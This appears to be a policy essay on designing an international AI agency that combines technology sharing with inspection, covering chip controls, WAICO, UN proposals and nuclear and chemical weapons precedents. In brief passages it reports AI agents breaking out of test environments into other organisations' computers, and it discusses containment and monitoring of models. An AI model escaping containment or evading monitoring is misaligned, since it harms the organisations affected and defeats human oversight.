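If weights are too easy to copy, governments might control the machines that produce them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that proposals to control the inputs to AI focus on advanced chips, which they compare to fissile material. A frontier model needs many thousands of these chips. Like fissile material, they are physical, scarce and hard to make, so inspectors can count them.

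AI chips look easier to control than dual-use nuclear goods in one respect. Belfield points out that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. The largest data centres are also difficult to hide because they use as much electricity as a city.

Chips are more like centrifuges than plutonium, because they are used to make a model, whereas plutonium is the explosive itself. Once training ends, someone can carry the model out of the building on a few hard disks and run it on far fewer machines than training required. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match frontier models within a year. An agency that controlled every new chip would still have no control over models already in circulation.

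Physics fixes the amount of plutonium a given bomb design needs, but the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model released in December 2025, took a fifth as much compute to train as GPT-4 did in 2023 and scored 20 points higher on Epoch's index. Some of the saving may come from training on stronger models' answers.

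This weakens any rule based on a fixed threshold. European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open models when it appeared in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the EU threshold. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms, or in training models across many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling.

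Smuggling is another difficulty. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had moved at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips. Gomes cites this case as evidence that restrictions fail, but it counts equally against his own plan, which depends on governments knowing where the chips are.

He wants new chips to keep tamper-resistant records of large training runs and to report periodically to a licensing authority. Chips already in use would stay outside the system for years. Today's secure hardware is also mostly built into ordinary processors, which ran models about 12 times more slowly than AI chips in one set of tests.

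If chip controls let a government switch off a data centre abroad, it could also use that power in a trade dispute, or against a company or research group it disliked. Gomes would require several governments to approve any shutdown order and would have outsiders audit the records. Buyers, including allies, may still hesitate. Countries that saw exporters rewrite their nuclear fuel contracts in 1978 have good reason to ask who could shut down their data centres.

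## Which proposed AI agencies combine sharing with restraint?

By December 2026 nobody had set up an AI agency that combines sharing with restraint, though some proposals would do so. The one new organisation with member states, founded in Shanghai in July 2026, is mainly about sharing. The governments and scientists who want a body to restrain AI have said little about what countries would get for joining it.

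### Two agencies modelled on the IAEA

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency two years before the idea became popular. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) leaves most risks to industry standards and national law, and gives the agency a few "red lines" to enforce. These would forbid autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control" and AI systems that pose a real risk of escaping control altogether. He also suggests a rule that someone with a presence in at least one country must be answerable for whatever an AI system does.

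Chesterman's proposed bargain follows the IAEA's. Most countries would get access to the technology, and the leading ones would accept limits because they cannot expect to keep their lead in AI weapons for long. But he doubts that the United States and China would submit to an outside body. His ban on weapons would also make his agency harder to establish than the IAEA, which countries could join without giving up any weapons.

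Belfield (2024) stays closer to the nuclear model. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries follow them, and promote research and access. He takes its mandate almost word for word from Article II of the IAEA Statute. The agency would "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of frontier AI models to peace, health and prosperity". It would also ensure, so far as it is able, that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI unsafely or insecurely.

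The second half of this mandate would make Belfield's agency responsible for everyone's frontier AI, whereas the original covers only the help the IAEA gives or supervises. Belfield also drops the phrase "military purpose", so a military model that met the safety and security standards would not break the rule.

### How Belfield would tie chips to compliance

The agency would have little power of its own. Its leverage would come from a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the NPT. The two would work together as follows:

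1. Each government regulates frontier AI at home. Developers must report any training run above a set amount of compute, assess its risks, protect the model from theft and have it tested before release.
2. The agency turns these national rules into common standards.
3. It checks whether countries meet them. At first it compares companies' published promises with what they do. Later it monitors large data centres remotely and may send inspectors.
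4. The countries that make advanced AI chips agree not to export large quantities of them to any country that the agency has not found compliant.
5. A country that fails the test loses its supply until it complies.

Stockpiling would not protect a country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The exporters would keep a register of where each advanced chip goes. The register could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. The exporters could also test a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal. If a chip that should be in Amsterdam were in Shanghai, some 9,000 kilometres away, a signal from Amsterdam and the chip's reply would together take at least about 60 milliseconds, because no signal travels faster than light.

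Belfield expects his plan to take years or decades. He notes that the IAEA did not agree on its model for NPT inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. The first stage, in which government institutes test new frontier models, has begun. Later stages, such as trial inspections of data centres, would need governments to agree on far more.

The arrangement would put pressure on only a few countries. It covers less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. That narrow scope would spare ordinary businesses, but a country wanting a few dozen chips for its hospitals would also lose nothing by staying out. The arrangement would most affect countries planning very large data centres, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Belfield admits that they might resent it.

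The agency would have to offer everyone else something more, and this is the least developed part of the plan. Belfield mentions training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good, but gives no budget or way of choosing recipients. He does point to French proposals, made before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, and a World AI Organization to set binding standards. The summit produced Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, but no World AI Organization.

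The other gap is China's likely absence. Belfield would like every leading AI country to belong, but he expects an agency of US allies without China because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He argues that China would fare better under his scheme than under the current controls, since it would at least have a way to regain access to chips. That offer matters less if China can do without American chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Huawei showed a cluster of 8,192 AI chips designed to work without American semiconductors, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*.

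The American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a looser arrangement in "Chips for Peace" (2024), a title that echoes Eisenhower's speech. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using measures such as chip export controls to stop non-members from undercutting these efforts. A few governments could start this without founding an agency. As in Belfield's plan, however, the countries that control the chips would also decide what counts as safe.

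### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August there were 38 founders.

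No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was considering its invitation in August.

The organisation aims to encourage international cooperation, widen access to AI and promote safe and ethical systems. Its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a body that coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states.

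None of these functions involves inspection. The fullest account of the agreement is a column by the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik in the newspaper Kommersant, *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). She describes two permanent bodies, a council and a secretariat, and no standing group of independent technical experts. Members settle disputes by consultation and cannot be forced into arbitration. Such an organisation would struggle to verify anything, even if its members wanted it to.

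The agreement also covers only civilian AI. WAICO could still check for misuse, much as IAEA inspectors check whether civilian nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, but it would need a mandate to do so. The autonomous weapons that most concern Chesterman would remain outside its scope.

Some of WAICO's supporters want it to do more. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argued that it should both monitor compliance with safety standards and redistribute technology. Advanced members would pay into a technology transfer fund, and members would share a pool of compute. Huang suggests starting with a general treaty and adding stricter obligations by protocol. The agreement signed eight days before his article appeared looks much weaker than his proposal.

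### What WAICO's members get

Every member has one vote in WAICO's council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Developing countries therefore have more formal power in WAICO than in the IAEA.

Sytnik doubts that equal votes will mean equal influence. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the official keeper of the agreement. The rules call for regional balance in choosing the council's chair and the secretariat's staff, but they do not require regions to take turns. Besides annual dues, the organisation may accept money from governments, companies and individuals, with no limit on any one donor's share and no compulsory public register of gifts. The IAEA's experience with earmarked gifts suggests that donors will strongly influence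 which projects go ahead.

China's own promises are the most concrete benefits so far. AI Central reports that China offered developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and research over five years, and said it would bring its Mazu weather-prediction system to 30 countries. If all the places went to WAICO's 37 other founders, each would get about 27 a year. But China made the offer to developing countries in general, so a government may not need to join WAICO to benefit.

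Many members want more than training. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for "fair, non-discriminatory, and affordable access" to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran makes much the same argument about nuclear technology. A council majority can endorse such a demand, but the countries and companies that own the chips and models will decide whether to meet it.

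Joining WAICO may also put a country's access to American technology at risk. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement soon after joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply of chips and other AI technology. Sytnik writes that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the alliance. If the United States carries this out, it will be making access to technology conditional, as Belfield suggests, but on political loyalty instead of safety.

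WAICO was still being set up at the end of 2026. China was the first founder to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Russian news site Klerk.ru reported that a government decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November.

### The UN's network and fund

The United Nations had considered sharing AI before China founded WAICO. In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a network of training centres that would offer expertise, data and compute to countries that lack them. It also proposed a global fund to help pay for these. The advisers did not recommend an agency with inspectors, though they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew.

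Governments moved faster on the advisers' proposals for research and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set out how an international scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance would work. The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue supplies AI or inspects it.

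The fund has made less progress. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking for contributions toward a $3 billion target, more than 20 times the annual target of the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund. The AI fund would also depend on voluntary contributions, as the IAEA's does.

The network the advisers wanted may have got further. Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) reports that members of a "Global AI Capacity Development Network" took part in a forum in Shanghai in July 2026. The name is almost the same, but it is unclear whether this network is carrying out the advisers' plan.

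### Calls for restraint first

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the most prominent government initiative for an inspecting body in September 2026. A News reported that Støre compared the body he wanted to the IAEA. The body would set standards, help verify that developers follow them, and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. The two leaders also ask companies to test models before release and to let qualified outsiders evaluate them, but they do not ask anyone to slow down.

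The appeal had 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy did not sign, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026). Stubb argued that the United States and China would see some kind of safety barrier as in their own interest, and the appeal remains open to them. Unless they join, the new body would have no authority in the two countries that dominate frontier AI.

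The appeal says that countries in all regions should have scientific capacity, expertise and reliable evaluation. These would help a government judge whether a model is safe to use, but the appeal does not promise access to the model or the chips to run it. Støre's office said that the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits must not widen, but the appeal does not give the proposed institution the task of closing it.

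On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body with a narrower job. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber skills and keep a register of serious security incidents. The scientists also want developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. They wrote after several incidents in which AI systems broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, and they argued that voluntary promises were not enough.

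Their plan may be easier to agree on than Støre and Stubb's, because a register of incidents is cheaper than an inspectorate and useful to every developer. Countries without developers would gain only a safer world, and they would gain that whether or not they joined. A few days earlier the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, although the Commission had signed the Norwegian-Finnish appeal only weeks before. The two positions are compatible, since European law does not reach every American or Chinese laboratory, but Virkkunen's remark suggests little urgency.

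In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western experts meeting in Venice also called for an international body to coordinate national AI safety authorities. The group was convened by Bengio, Stuart Russell and two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Under their proposal, countries would have to register advanced models and agree on warning signs that trigger action. The proposal shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on such a body, but neither the Chinese nor the US government has adopted it.

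### OpenAI's limits and Guterres's deadline

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

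They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The score is easy to compute, but an average over many subjects could hide a large gain in a dangerous one, such as making pathogens.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check whether companies comply, or what would happen to those that did not. An international agency could do the checking. OpenAI says it wants common rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. This would give developers a reason to join, but it would do nothing for countries that have no developers.

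The table sets out the main proposals and bodies as they stood in December 2026.

| Proposal or body | Main functions | Members | Reason to join | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both jobs** | | | | |
| Chesterman's agency | Red lines on weapons and uncontrollable AI; access to technology | Intended for all states | Access for most; limits on rivals for the leaders | Proposed 2021 |
| Belfield's agency | Standards, inspection, access | Probably US allies | Advanced chips | Proposed 2024 |
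| Chips for Peace | National regulation, benefit sharing, export controls | The United States and allies | Chips and a share in AI's benefits | Proposed 2024 |
| **Mainly sharing** | | | | |
| WAICO | Access, technical standards, training, joint projects | 38 founders | Technology, training and an equal vote | Signed July 2026; ratification under way |
| UN network and fund | Training, compute and money | Intended for all UN members | Aid | Proposed 2024; fund seeking money in 2026 |
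| **Mainly restraint** | | | | |
| Norwegian-Finnish body | Standards, verification, meetings when AI reaches set capabilities | 22 signatories to the appeal | Expertise and evaluation | Appeal, September 2026 |
| Scientists' body | Containment standards, incident register | Not settled | Greater safety | Open letter, October 2026 |
| OpenAI's limits | Shared ceilings on capability | AI companies | Rivals bound by the same rules | Proposed November 2026 |

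Guterres has pressed governments to act quickly. On 24 November Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported his call for governments to set up, within a year, a framework for managing AI's risks that is open to all countries. He had also attended WAICO's launch, where he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

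A year is enough to sign an agreement. China took about that long to get from proposing WAICO to holding its founding ceremony, but WAICO's founders took on few obligations. The IAEA took more than three and a half years to get from Eisenhower's speech to the Statute's entry into force, even though joining it brought no inspections. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline he set.

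## Should one AI agency do both jobs?

In 2023 Harry Law and Lewis Ho, then researchers at Google DeepMind, asked this question in "Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?" They looked back at the circumstances of Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and answered cautiously. Hatz reports that they consider software harder to monitor than nuclear material and think it would be inappropriate to copy any single existing institution. That leaves open whether a newly designed agency should both share AI and inspect it.

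### What sharing is meant to achieve

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies three motives behind calls to share AI's benefits. Some people want to help poorer countries grow. Others want those countries to develop and regulate AI on their own terms, which the report calls technological self-determination. Governments that lead in AI may share its benefits to win markets, allies or support for safety rules. An agency with a dual mandate relies on this third motive, which can conflict with the second, because a country that wants to depend less on others will not welcome help that it would lose for breaking a rule written abroad.

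Suppliers can share the resources for building AI, access to finished models, or money. Money is the easiest to share without spreading dangerous capabilities, although a recipient could spend it on chips. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of the world's output. Governments could also tax AI profits, or buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

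The difficulty is getting anyone to pay. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, but it has since dropped the cap. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

The offer must also be worth something to the recipient. In January 2025 it cost about $18 to have a leading model read a million tokens (pieces of words) and write a million more. That was 9 per cent of India's monthly output per person and 17 per cent of Ethiopia's, but prices were falling fast. If governments can soon buy what they need cheaply, an agency gains little influence by giving it away. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access, so Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with digital infrastructure and narrow applications, which carry little risk. But laying cables doesn't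 require an inspectorate, and tying that help to inspection could delay it.

### What do states outside the lead want?

Many countries want the means to build AI as well as to use it. China drafted a resolution on helping countries develop their AI capacity, more than 140 states sponsored it, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote in July 2024. In its AI strategy of the same month, the African Union calls for investment in local data, computing infrastructure and skills. Neither document includes an offer to accept inspection in return.

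They also want a say in the rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none.

However, some governments would choose computing power, others cheap access to models, and others cash. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, add that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how the benefits spread. Dennis and colleagues take their account of poorer countries' wishes mostly from UN bodies and other researchers, so it offers little evidence of what a finance minister would accept in exchange for inspections. They propose a forum where governments could negotiate that exchange directly.

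### The case for joining the jobs

A country with few AI companies may see no benefit in safety rules. It would have to enforce them, and might fear that they would hold back any industry it hoped to build. Assistance could give it a reason to accept the rules, which matters because developers could otherwise move their data centres to countries outside the agreement. But the IAEA's assistance did more to keep states in the Agency than to win their consent to inspection, and the United States and China, the two countries an AI inspectorate needs most, do not need the training courses it could offer.

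The argument from legitimacy is stronger. If a few leading countries set up an agency that only inspects, other countries will suspect them of protecting their lead. Giving the other countries useful help and a vote would make that suspicion less plausible, though it would not remove the inequality.

An agency must also recruit people who understand frontier models. Top researchers at leading companies can earn more than $1 million a year, which no international body will match. Wasil and colleagues suggest that these researchers may prefer an organisation with a positive, inventive purpose to one that only polices. This is plausible, but an inspectorate could attract them with a good research laboratory, without running an aid programme.

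Finally, the agency could cut off access to rented computing power within minutes, which might give it more leverage than the IAEA has ever had.

Recipients may describe the same power as coercion. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. These states could also wait until a country's public services depend on a model, then threaten to switch it off.

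### The case for keeping them apart

Governments that exported nuclear technology weakened inspection more than the IAEA's promotional role did. An AI agency could have a worse conflict of interest, because it would probably get its models and computing power from the companies it inspects. If one company supplied most of the agency's cloud computing, a finding against that company could end the agency's aid programme. The IAEA depends heavily on a few governments, but not on any one reactor manufacturer.

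Sharing could also undermine the agency's own inspectors if it spreads dangerous capability, because it can give more people the means to misuse AI and add competitors at the frontier. Dennis and colleagues cite a model of technology races in which sharing narrows the gap between leader and follower, so a follower that would have stayed out may decide it has a chance of winning. Sharing profits could have the opposite effect, since a country that expects a reliable share has less reason to race.

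The third danger is that assistance becomes an entitlement. The IAEA's staff came to believe that they had no authority to refuse a member. An AI agency might find it even harder to refuse once clinics and schools relied on its models, because cutting off a government would also hurt patients and pupils. But if the agency made it easy to cut off help, cautious governments would not rely on it. One partial solution is to keep existing services running and withhold only new computing power.

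A combined agency could also become too broad to do either job well. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* cautions the UN against creating a broad AI agency without a specific mandate.

### Does the nuclear model fit AI at all?

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the comparison altogether. Governments founded the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do, whereas in 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They also point out that bombs need special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can measure. AI is general-purpose software made for mass use, and open models make it even harder to contain. They still call the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq as the exception.

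Belfield replies to both objections. He says that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing each new model will show how serious the threat is. He accepts that a finished model is intangible, but argues that training one is a large physical undertaking. If the trends he describes continue, a single training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Inspectors could monitor the run much as they monitor enrichment.

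Events have strengthened his first reply. By late 2026 AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers, which showed that the danger was real, though not that it was on the scale of nuclear war. His second reply does not address the copying of finished models.

Afina and Lewis prefer two other models: the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before companies may sell them, and the UN-backed panel that assesses climate science. Neither distributes the technology it examines. Afina and Lewis's objection is to inspection, since an agency can provide training courses and hospital software without having to count material as nuclear inspectors do. But the objection also threatens the link between the two jobs, because an agency cannot make assistance depend on obeying the rules if its inspectors cannot tell which countries obey them.

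Hatz's review partly defends the analogy. She found that researchers often use nuclear history for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike, such as analysing rivalry, identifying policies likely to fail, or showing that governments once took radical proposals seriously. According to one study she reviewed, AI agreements may be no harder to verify than nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. The review collects these arguments without testing them, so it cannot show that an AI inspectorate would work. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the IAEA's tools one at a time with the needs of AI governance, which is more useful than accepting or rejecting the whole analogy.

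### The chemical weapons precedent

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has combined inspection with assistance since 1997. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all 193 OPCW members, including the great powers. Article XI gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes. The OPCW also trains specialists in chemical safety.

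Trade probably did more than this assistance to bring in countries with large chemical industries. Since 2000, members have been forbidden to trade certain listed chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose business. American chemical companies supported ratification partly for that reason. The OPCW's experience therefore supports Belfield's idea of using access to chips as an incentive to join more than it supports a modest aid programme.

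Article XI has also caused a dispute familiar to the IAEA's members. Iran and other developing countries have used the article's promise of exchange as a legal argument against export controls coordinated by a group of mostly Western suppliers, which they say violate it. The suppliers answer that the convention also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons.

Any member of the OPCW can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at 12 hours' notice. The accused state may not refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. Yet no member has ever asked for one, perhaps because governments fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

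Syria shows the limits of withholding benefits. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The convention's members suspended its voting rights in 2021, and in 2023 they recommended that governments stop selling it certain chemicals and equipment. Neither step secured Syria's cooperation, and inspectors gained wider access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

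### Four ways to arrange the two jobs

A single agency could give both jobs to the same staff and director. Or it could separate its inspectors from the rest of the staff, giving them their own chief, their own budget funded by compulsory contributions, and the right to publish their findings. The IAEA and the OPCW don't fully separate the two jobs, because one director oversees both.

The third possibility is two bodies and a rule that the supplier helps only countries the inspectorate has certified. Belfield's chip agreement would work this way, though his agency would also share some benefits itself. The last is two bodies with no such rule. That could happen by default if WAICO concentrates on sharing while the Norwegian and Finnish leaders get the inspecting body they want. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects several overlapping bodies to govern AI and considers it essential to manage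 the resulting fragmentation.

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the nuclear and chemical cases, because no AI agency of any of these kinds exists yet.

| Design | Incentive to join | Independence of inspectors | Risk of spread | Secure funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | Strong if the help is valuable | Weak, because the director must also protect the aid programme | Moderate, because aid staff can consult inspectors but also overrule them | Mixed, because a dispute over aid can hold up money for inspection |
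| One agency, walled-off departments | About as strong | Moderate to strong, depending on who appoints the chief inspector | Low if an open safeguards question stops risky aid | Good for inspection, uncertain for aid |
| Two bodies linked by conditionality | Strong only if the supplier controls something scarce | Strong in law, but governments will lobby over each certificate | Low while the supplier obeys the rule | Separate budgets, but donors must support both |
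| Two unlinked bodies | Strong for the sharing body, weak for the inspectorate | Strongest, because no aid depends on the findings | High, because the supplier may not know of any doubts | Poor for an inspectorate that most countries have no reason to fund |

### A doubtful declaration

Suppose that a middle-income country declares a data centre with 4,000 advanced AI chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so the centre should need:

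4,000 × 1.4 kW = 5.6 megawatts

Electricity records show 14 megawatts of use. The extra 8.4 megawatts could power another 6,000 chips or ordinary web servers. The government says it powers web servers and offers to let inspectors visit in four months. Meanwhile, it asks to use 2,000 chips for a year to train a medical model in the country's own languages.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the request amounts to:

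2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

This is two and a half times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The purpose is medical, but the same chips could train a powerful general-purpose model.

**One agency.** The director can offer the government the chips next month if it admits inspectors this month. But the aid staff want their project to go ahead, and members that receive aid may object to punishing a country on the evidence of an electricity bill, so the director may be tempted to accept the explanation about web servers.

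If the departments are walled off from each other, the inspectors can record an open question without having to consider the medical project. Under the agency's rules, the aid department then keeps training doctors but holds back the chips. The chief inspector needs a deadline for settling the question, or the government could lose its project to a slow investigation.

If two linked bodies split the jobs, the outcome depends on how the rule treats unresolved doubts about a country's compliance. If the country keeps its certificate until inspectors prove a violation, it can collect the chips while it delays the inspectors, much as Syria kept its IAEA assistance. If any doubt suspends the certificate, a rival government can block the project by making an accusation. A better rule would suspend only large amounts of computing power, and only if the country refused to allow a visit within, say,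 30 days.

With two unlinked bodies, the supplier approves the request on its medical merits and may never hear about the electricity records. The inspectors can report the discrepancy without worrying about the project, but they have nothing to offer the country in exchange for an earlier visit. If the undeclared chips exist, the country now has 12,000 chips to use instead of the 4,000 it declared.

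How the supplier delivers the computing power may matter as much as the choice of design. If it rents out chips in its own data centre, it can release one month's use at first, about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the rest once inspectors have visited. The first month's use should be ample for adapting an existing open model to medical work in local languages. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also classify customers' work to check that nobody is using shared computing power to train a high-risk model.

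The government may still refuse these terms, even if it has no hidden chips, because they would let a foreign supplier watch its work and stop it at any time.
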